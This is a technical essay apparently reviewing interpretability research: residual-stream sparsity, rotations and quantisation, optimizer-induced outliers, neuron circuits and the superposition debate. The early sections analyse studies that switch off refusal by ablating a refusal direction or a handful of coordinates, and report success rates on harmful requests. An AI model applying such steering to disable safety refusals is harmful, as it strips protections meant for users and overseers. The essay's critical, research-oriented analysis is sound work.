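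They then pruned the correction αP, keeping only entries more than two standard deviations from the average. This left 96 to 213 entries, or 3.8% to 5.1% of the total, and changed success rates by less than 5 percentage points. They did not prune the target vector v.

The cutoff almost entirely determines how many entries remain, since 4.6% of the entries of any Gaussian vector are more than two standard deviations from the mean. Those entries would hold about 26% of the squared length. Success rates hardly changed after the correction lost roughly three quarters of its squared length, which is more informative than the number of entries that remained.

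Even this result is weaker than it looks. In one of the five models, Llama Nemotron 4B, the best setting found for two of the three topics was no correction. There was nothing to prune, yet the paper lists 158 and 154 remaining entries. Pruning should not have changed the steering vector in these cases, but between 3.6% and 5.7% of answers switched from harmful to safe, and about as many switched the other way. These switches presumably reflect variation between runs. In the remaining cases, about 2% to 9% of answers switched in each direction, and much of that may be the same kind of variation.

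According to the paper's formula, the cutoff applies in whitened coordinates, so it is also not quite right to call the 100 to 200 entries residual-stream coordinates. Converting back would spread each entry over many residual-stream coordinates.

### Why might nine coordinates be enough?

In Llama 3.2 3B, the nine coordinates with the largest gradients switched off refusals almost as well as the whole steering vector, while the nine largest coordinates switched off few. Size can't explain this result. In a Gaussian vector with 3,072 entries, the nine largest account for about 3% of the squared length, which gives a cosine of 0.18 with the full vector, and any other nine account for less.

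One possible reason is that the network is unusually sensitive to those nine coordinates. Before each block, the normalisation step multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor, which amplifies some of them before they reach the later layers. The share of coordinates that Cheng and colleagues removed at each threshold roughly shows how much the gradients vary. In Llama 3.2 3B, 51.8% of the gradients were below 0.5 in size, 83.5% below 1 and 96.2% below 1.5. A Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.71 would give almost the same shares (51.8%, 84.1% and 96.5%), but it would put only about one gradient above 2.5, whereas the model had nine.

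The nine coordinates are therefore the far end of a fairly smooth distribution, with no obvious gap between a few refusal coordinates and the rest. Their gradients are at least three and a half times the standard deviation, but that advantage alone is unlikely to make up for the loss of the other 3,063 coordinates.

The full vector may also be much stronger than necessary. Once steering is strong enough to make the model answer a request, strengthening it further doesn't improve the score. In Llama 3.2 3B, a random sixth of the coordinates was enough to make the model answer most harmful requests. If the full vector has that much excess strength, a few very sensitive coordinates might be enough to steer the model.

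Another possibility is that Cheng and colleagues rescaled the pruned vectors, though the paper doesn't mention doing so. Setting coordinates to zero shortens a vector, and multiplying the remaining entries can restore its length. If the original vector was roughly Gaussian, the nine remaining entries would have to be multiplied by about 18 if they were of typical size, and by at least 5.6 even if they were the largest. The result would then show that nine coordinates can switch off refusal when their values are much larger than in the original vector, but not that they carried most of that vector's effect.

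Pruned vectors raised perplexity on ordinary text more than full vectors did, which gives some reason to suspect rescaling. Perplexity in Llama 3.2 3B was 11.99 without steering, 15.79 with the full vector and 20.89 with nine coordinates. In Gemma 2 2B it was 17.63 with the full vector and 21.33 with 0.8% of the coordinates, even though the pruned vector had lost most of its effect on refusal. Without rescaling, the nine-coordinate vector would be much shorter than the full one and should disturb the model less. It could disturb the model more only if the discarded coordinates had been offsetting damage done by the ones that remained.

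Shrinking the full vector to the length of the pruned one, without removing any coordinates, could separate these explanations. If the shrunken vector still switched refusal off, the original was stronger than necessary. If it failed while the pruned vector's nine coordinates succeeded, the choice of coordinates would matter.

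## Does the sparsity belong to the model or to the coordinates used to measure it?

Sparsity counted in neurons belongs to the model, because the architecture fixes which numbers are neurons. If we count residual-stream coordinates instead, the result also depends on the choice of axes, since an engineer can rewrite the model in other axes without changing its outputs.

### The same model in different axes

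Each block of a transformer reads the residual stream x through one weight matrix, W_in, and adds the output of another, W_out, back to the stream. Write n for the hidden numbers that enter W_out. Now take a rotation matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = I, and replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. Then

(W_in Qᵀ)(Qx) = W_in x

Qx + (Q W_out)n = Q(x + W_out n)

The first line shows that the block receives the same input as before, so it computes the same n. The second shows that the new stream is the old one rotated. The same holds at every layer, and a final Qᵀ in the matrix that produces the predictions cancels the rotation.

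Llama models normalise activations by dividing by their root mean square and multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but the learned factors would give a different result in rotated axes. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) therefore folds the factors into the next weight matrix before rotating anything.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a 200-million-weight model. The model's normalisation had a single learned factor. The rotations changed its loss, about 3.02, by much less than training with a different random seed does.

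Rotation can greatly change the number of important coordinates, however, even though the rotated model refuses the same requests in the same words. Averages rotate along with the activations, so the rotated model's refusal direction is Qr. If the first row of Q is r/‖r‖, Qr has only one nonzero coordinate, while another choice of Q spreads the direction evenly over all the coordinates. After a random rotation, the largest 55% or so of the coordinates would make up 95% of the squared length, close to the 51% to 54% that Siu and colleagues found in the models' own axes.

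The nine coordinates that switched off refusal in Llama 3.2 3B also depend on the choice of axes. Cheng and colleagues selected them by gradient, and a rotation Q turns the average gradient g into Qg. If the first axis pointed along g, a single coordinate would carry all of s·g, the estimated effect of a small edit. The smallest possible count is therefore not very informative. A more useful test is whether the model's own axes give a smaller count than randomly chosen ones.

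### Rotating outliers away

Engineers already use this freedom in quantisation, which means storing numbers with few bits. Very large activations make this difficult, so QuaRot spreads large values across coordinates with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have size 1/√d and differ only in sign. With two coordinates, it turns (10, 0) into (7.1, 7.1).

LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so each entry of the rotation matrix is 1/64 in size. The model's massive activations occur in only two coordinates, and the largest are 2,622 and 1,547. After the rotation, together they contribute at most (2,622 + 1,547)/64, or about 65, to any coordinate. A massive activation must exceed 100 by definition, so the rotated model would have none, although its outputs are the same. Rotating the axes doesn't change a vector's length. At a token with both of those values, the residual stream has a length of about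 3,000, while at an ordinary token it is probably closer to 20. The model therefore produces enormous vectors at one or two tokens whichever axes are used, but their concentration in two coordinates depends on the choice of axes.

Ashkboos and colleagues plotted the inputs to an MLP block in the same model before and after the rotation, which removed the outliers. They then stored the weights, activations, and cached keys and values of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 4 bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy.

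According to *DFRot* (2024), later methods such as SpinQuant and OSTQuant train the rotation instead of choosing it at random, which improves results considerably. The choice of rotation matters here because rounding treats each coordinate separately, and without rounding every rotation would give the same outputs.

### Why neurons are different

The same trick doesn't work on neurons, because the MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each hidden number separately. For example, SiLU turns the pair (4, −4) into about (3.93, −0.07). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, it becomes (5.66, 0), which SiLU leaves almost unchanged. Rotating back then gives (3.99, −3.99) instead of (3.93, −0.07). An engineer can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the layer's function, but generally can't mix them. QuaRot therefore rotates the neurons' activations only after the nonlinearity,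 while the model is running, and cancels that rotation in the down projection.

Neurons have a privileged basis because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. The outputs of an MLP block are sums of neurons' contributions, and no such nonlinearity acts on them. Arora and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks that require choosing a singular or plural verb to match a subject. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their average values. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs.

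The two kinds of circuit describe the same computation, since the down projection calculates the outputs from the neurons alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 5 and a vector of (0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1). The output is (1.5, −1, 2, 0.5), so one important neuron has become four important coordinates, and in a real model it could become thousands. The neuron circuit can therefore be smaller even though an MLP block usually has more neurons than outputs (8,192 against 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B).

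Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap, but the ranking method may account for some of it. The factor of 100 comes from integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. A second method, RelP, produced better circuits for both neurons and MLP outputs. Repeating the comparison after randomly rotating the MLP outputs would help test the hypothesis. If their axes have no special role, the circuits should stay about the same size.

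### How training can favour some axes

Large features in the residual stream are concentrated in a small number of outlier coordinates. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with activations above 6 in magnitude. This is unexpected because only the normalisation step in the architecture depends on the residual stream's axes, so large features ought to spread over many coordinates.

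They measured this more generally with kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of the activations with the square of their variance:

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²

Here E is the average over one token's coordinates and μ is their mean. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If one coordinate is much larger than all the others, the kurtosis is close to the number of coordinates. Features that point in random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3. The model's activations had a kurtosis of about 3 after a random rotation, but a far higher one in the original axes.

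To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed rotations built in. In one, every block used the same set of axes, but the residual stream carried information between blocks in a different set. Outliers appeared in the blocks' axes but not in the stream's. In another model, each block had its own axes, and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work. These results, and tests that ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors, led the researchers to suspect Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights during training. They didn't test this directly.

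The direction of Adam's step depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, whatever the axes, but Adam divides the update to each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose two weights have gradients (3, 1). Gradient descent moves along (3, 1), while Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size and so moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (√10, 0), and both methods move along it.

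Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-weight model separately with Adam and gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, even though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They conclude that Adam is the main cause of the outliers, but leave open exactly how it produces them.

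Later experiments suggest that Adam isn't the only cause. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the result back. They trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with a modified softmax that lets attention weights sum to less than 1.

| Training algorithm | Learned factors in normalisation | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
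|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230 | 629 | 26.6 |
| Adam | One in total | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | One in total | 5.0 | 18 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One in total | 3.0 | 44 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 381 | 737 | 26.7 |

The gradient-descent run was eight times as long as the others. OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when the normalisation step had a single learned factor. The outliers came back when it had one factor per coordinate, so normalisation can also favour some axes.

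The ordinary softmax also brought outliers back, mostly at the first token. In a longer run with OrthoAdam, a single normalisation factor and ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 elsewhere. Something other than Adam's axes or separate normalisation factors must therefore have concentrated those first-token values in a few coordinates.

Muon, a newer training algorithm, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the gradient as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ contains the sizes of the gradient's separate parts, and uses UVᵀ as the update. If we rotate the axes by Q, the gradient becomes QUΣVᵀ and the update becomes QUVᵀ, which is the old update rotated by Q. So Muon, like gradient descent, doesn't favour any axes.

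Changing the algorithm alone may not be enough, though. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon, partly because Adam still trained the embeddings, which turn tokens into the first residual stream. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced it to 361. Park and colleagues reduced it to 0.04 by keeping Adam for the embeddings and adding both a single normalisation factor and an extra matrix that mixes the embedding coordinates. With only one of these two changes, it was at least 67.

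*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon. Counts of important coordinates in models trained with Adam may not apply to these models. They may still have outliers, though, since Muon made so little difference on its own.

These experiments are all about the sizes of activations. They show that some axes are special, but not that refusal or any other particular behaviour aligns with those axes.

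### A random rotation that doesn't test the axes

Siu and colleagues argue that refusal does line up with the model's axes. As a control, they applied five random rotations to each model's refusal direction r, kept only the largest coordinates of each rotated vector (51% to 54% of them, as in the original experiment), and steered the model with the result. On average, the rotated vectors achieved 0.6% to 11.2% of the full edit's success rate on harmful requests, compared with 97% to 101.5% for the original direction with the same number of coordinates.

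Siu and colleagues rotated only the direction and left the activations unchanged, according to their appendix, which makes the control uninformative about the axes. A randomly rotated vector is a random direction, almost at right angles to r. In a model with 3,072 coordinates, its cosine similarity with r would typically be about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Ablating it would leave about 99.97% of the activation difference along r, so the model should go on refusing even if every coordinate of the rotated vector were kept. Siu and colleagues don't report results for the full rotated vector.

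Discarding coordinates is unlikely to be why the rotated vectors failed, because the retained coordinates of a random direction would hold 93% to 95% of its squared length, almost the same share as in the original experiment. The small differences between models are also consistent with the rotated vectors having no effect. These vectors scored highest in Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B (about 11%), the same two models that scored highest (12% to 15%) when Siu and colleagues steered with only the smallest coordinates of r. Both sets of scores may largely reflect how often these models answer harmful requests without effective steering.

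A better control would change the axes but keep the direction. The experimenter would rotate r, keep its k largest coordinates there, and rotate the result back:

r_Q = Qᵀ(m ⊙ Qr)

where m is 1 for the retained coordinates and 0 for the rest. The edit would then subtract the usual amount along r_Q instead of r:

v′ = v − (v·r / ‖r‖²) r_Q

If every coordinate is kept, r_Q equals r and the edit is ordinary directional ablation, so any loss of effect must come from discarding coordinates in the new axes. Rotating the whole model, as QuaRot does, and repeating the original experiment on the rotated model would give the same test. If the model's own axes matter, keeping k coordinates in them should work better than keeping k coordinates in random axes, averaged over many rotations.

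At the 95% threshold, r_Q would probably switch off refusal almost as well as the original pruned vector, because with about half of the coordinates it would still hold 93% to 95% of the squared length of r. The test would be more revealing with far fewer coordinates.

The nine coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B would be a good test case. In the model's own axes, all nine had gradient magnitudes above 2.5. After a random rotation, the gradients should follow a Gaussian distribution, and the nine largest would have magnitudes above about 2.1. The model's own axes therefore have a modest advantage. If nine coordinates in random axes also switched off refusal, the result would show how sensitive or how strongly steered the model is, but not that refusal occupies special coordinates.

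### Choosing a new dictionary

A sparse autoencoder goes further than a rotation. It rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training encourages all but a few of the f values to be zero, so a low count of active features is partly a result of how researchers train the autoencoder.

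Adding r itself to the dictionary would reduce the refusal direction to one feature, so a low count is stronger evidence of sparsity if the dictionary was finished before anyone looked for the behaviour. The strength of the evidence also depends on how well the dictionary reproduces the activation. Arora and colleagues allow the part that the autoencoder misses to count as one unit of a circuit, although that part is a vector that may involve every coordinate.

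Their comparison between neurons and autoencoder features also depended on the ranking method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits needed somewhat more units than autoencoder feature circuits. With RelP, which estimates each unit's effect using linear approximations of the nonlinear steps, the difference disappeared. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same prompts, ranking method, type of ablation and required faithfulness for every kind of unit. It should also test the complement of each circuit and use random units or random axes as a baseline.

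Percentages can still mislead, because the autoencoders in this comparison have eight times as many features as the activations have coordinates. A given number of features is therefore one-eighth the percentage that the same number of coordinates would be.

The same problem arises when we compare models that use the same kind of unit. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

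## How many neurons does a single prediction or skill need?

A few hundred neurons are enough for some narrow choices, such as whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Predicting ordinary text almost as well as the full model takes far more, from about 14,000 neurons per token in a very small model to 286,000 in a large one. A theory called superposition led many interpretability researchers to doubt for years that any small set of neurons would be enough even for a narrow choice.

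### Why many researchers expected no small set to be enough

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature is anything the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit in a third if it tolerates some overlap:

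| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can test for a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's row. If only A is present, the three tests give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a layer that turns negative numbers into zero detects A alone. If A and B are both present, their rows add to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give only 0.5. If all three are present, their rows cancel out and every test gives zero. Superposition therefore works only when few of the features occur together.

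Neuron 1 is active for all three features, and only neuron 2 distinguishes B from C. Removing either neuron disturbs at least two features. In a real model with thousands of neurons per layer, the hypothesis implies that every behaviour depends on many neurons and that every neuron contributes to many behaviours. This is a large part of why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to recover the separate features.

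The main evidence for superposition was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs with no obvious connection. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. In the simplest case, the features are exactly at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

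Anthropic also distinguishes superposition from composition, another way to spread information over several neurons. For example, one neuron for "red" and one for "square" can together represent a red square, though each neuron still has a clear meaning.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, 229,376 neurons write to 3,072 coordinates. Linsefors thinks superposition in the neurons would add too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also points out that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. These are reasons to doubt superposition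 in the neurons, but they don't directly test how many neurons a behaviour needs.

### About 200 neurons to choose between "is" and "are"

Arora and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons. They gave the model pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly it preferred the right verb form to the wrong one. In harder pairs, other words separated the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

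Switching off every neuron in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs. Arora and colleagues instead estimated all the effects at once with RelP, the ranking method that gave better circuits than integrated gradients:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record how much each neuron's activation differs between them.
2. Treat each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number taken from the run on the first sentence. This freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the σ(z) in SiLU(z) = z·σ(z). The model's output for that sentence stays the same.
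3. Calculate the gradient of the verb preference with respect to each neuron in this simplified model.
4. Multiply each gradient by the difference from step 1, and average the results over 300 pairs of sentences.

For a neuron with activation v(x) on the first sentence and v(x′) on the second, the estimated effect is

(v(x) − v(x′)) × (gradient of the verb preference in the simplified model)

Ordinary gradients can miss important inputs, and freezing part of the activation function helps correct this. For example, the SiLU function, z·σ(z), has a gradient of zero at z = −1.28, so the input seems to have no effect even though the output is −0.28. If σ(z) is frozen at 0.218, the gradient becomes 0.218, and multiplying it by the input gives the output of −0.28.

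RelP also needs a correction wherever the model multiplies two numbers. If a neuron's gate is 3 and its other input is 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each input by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves each credit so that the total is 6.

Arora and colleagues then kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects and replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages. They did this in the original model, on 40 new sentence pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. When they ablated those 200 and kept the rest, the model lost almost all of its preference for the right verb. Two hundred is 0.04% of the neurons at one token, and the true share is smaller because this count treats the same neuron at two tokens as two units.

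RelP also took only one backward pass through the network, while integrated gradients took ten. Neuron circuits stayed small even when the researchers searched with single sentences instead of contrasting pairs.

However, the count of 200 covers only the neurons needed to tell singular from plural in such sentences, not those needed to write one. Arora and colleagues ablated only neurons, so the attention blocks could still carry information from the subject to the verb. The average activations supplied whatever the test sentences had in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The score also compared only two forms of one verb, so a circuit could do well even if the ablated model preferred an unrelated word to both.

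The neurons also have many connections. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

To test a harder skill than choosing a verb form, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

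For each question, they added up the model's five highest next-token scores and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions, written by another language model, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

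Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer, usually in the way the group's label suggested. This was true of every group except "state". For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions by scaling the activation of a single neuron between zero and twice its usual value. The neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, belongs to the "say a capital" group. It seems to affect whether the model names a capital at all, which all 50 questions require, and probably doesn't store any particular capital.

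The 23 neurons are not a complete circuit for the answer, since the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to describe and didn't test whether the model could answer with those neurons alone. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many neurons does the whole prediction need?

To predict the next token in ordinary text, a model has to get the grammar, topic, facts and style right together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) measured how many neurons this takes in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. At each layer, the model routes each token to a few experts, which have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons (7.8%) with the strongest activations and set the others to zero.

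The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 would rise to about 8.5. That is a modest average increase over ordinary text, but the model could still have got much worse at some rarely used skill.

The 7.8% excludes the neurons in each layer's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that counting them raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. Ranking the shared expert's neurons together with the others lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

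The strongest neurons change from one token to the next, so a low share per token doesn't mean that the remaining neurons are useless. If every token used a random 7.8% of the neurons, 50 tokens would together use about 98% of them. Real tokens share more neurons than random choice would give, but this result still doesn't justify deleting 92% of the neurons.

inneratom-ai tested whether other models are equally sparse by applying the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, gives the average growth in the number needed each time model size doubles.

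| Family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the share needed could fall while the number needed rose. A researcher interested in efficiency could reasonably call the largest model the sparsest, but explaining one of its predictions neuron by neuron would take far more work than explaining one from the smallest model.

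These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the 200 neurons that controlled the choice between singular and plural verbs. OLMo 7B, which is close in size to Llama 3.1 8B, needed 105,000. Much of the gap must come from the task, because the loss depends on the probability of the right token among all possible tokens, while the verb test compared only two. But the methods also differ. The loss experiments set the discarded neurons to zero instead of their averages, which removes any constant that later layers rely on. They also ranked neurons by the strength of their activations. A strongly activated neuron can have little effect on the output, so ranking by estimated effect might give a smaller number. Separating these explanations would require running both tests on one model with the same ranking and ablation.

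### Facts can be spread out and still readable

Superposition would spread each prediction or skill over many neurons and make those neurons uninterpretable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that factual knowledge is spread over many neurons, but that most of them are interpretable.

Earlier studies mostly judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the residual stream, which is a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, it makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't include the name.

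Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each output of a network responds to small changes in each input. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions and uses the result to translate a vector in the middle of the network into tokens. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, those outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

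The lens is imperfect. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that distort the average, and they describe an improved version that mostly discards them. The true rate could be higher than 1%, because a concept the lens missed wouldn't have counted as a second concept.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model recalls facts through several interpretable paths.

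A prediction may not depend much on any single neuron. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 6 points, and ten neurons each contribute 1 point to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 5, so none is necessary for the correct answer, even though all ten might have obvious meanings. An experimenter has to remove seven to change the answer.

This also explains how changing one neuron could change most of the answers about state capitals, even though removing a few neurons normally doesn't erase a fact. Arora and colleagues changed a step common to all the questions, so the model answered with the state instead of its capital. That doesn't require removing the model's knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas.

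### Are neural networks "already clean"?

Much of the recent interest in neurons comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who also co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

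Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The network seemed to spread a feature for cars across a group of unrelated dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later layer uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. Cammarata also thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

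The two theories make different predictions about networks with too few neurons. Superposition predicts that unrelated concepts will share a neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 that differed 300-fold in size and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories instead. For example, one neuron might respond to cars in general, while a larger version had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Cammarata also improved the network's architecture without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of those in the improved version.

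For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Both the tools and the models have changed since then, so we can't tell from these figures how much either has improved.

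Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation a researcher is willing to include. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, and more weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines. This could count as one broad job or several. Cammarata doesn't think the exact figure matters much, and cares more about why the things that share a neuron belong together. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself".

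Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict when they activate. A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a vague description of the topic might be enough. A harder test used the descriptions to guess a neuron's activation at each token where it was strongly active. Putting these guesses back into the model repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that any such repair could achieve. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

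*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions how far the results extend. It argues that a description is useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test texts is very important. The post suggests testing on random words, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It also proposes judging an explanation of a neuron by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

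Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens sent to their expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Neither model was the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

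*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components (the directions of greatest variation) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did in AlexNet, an image network older than InceptionV1. This result may not hold for modern language models, because Cammarata attributes messy neurons in older image networks to flaws in their design.

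*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method for splitting up a language model's neurons. The method converts a neuron's weights into one score for each token in the vocabulary. If a neuron has a single coherent concept, a few tokens score far above the rest, so the scores have high kurtosis. The method rotates the weights to find directions with high kurtosis. It would be of little use if every neuron had just one meaning, but it could still be useful if only a minority had more than one.

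Cammarata and Hilton are partly arguing about different things. Cammarata mainly claims that a researcher can read most neurons one at a time, while Hilton's objection is about how much of the whole model anyone understands. Both could be right, because a model may need 286,000 readable neurons for one token, and a researcher who knows what each one does may still not know how they work together. A behaviour could also depend on just five neurons whose activity no one can describe. Neither the 90% figure nor the J-lens results show that a skill needs only a few neurons.

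### Neurons tied to hallucination

Some researchers claim to have found a few neurons behind a particular trait. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons connected with hallucination (giving false answers that sound plausible). They asked six models trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model answered. They trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false.

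The classifier gives each neuron a weight w. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on the total size of the weights. This penalty, known as L1, drives most of the weights to zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that keep a positive weight H-neurons. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows accuracy on ordinary trivia questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

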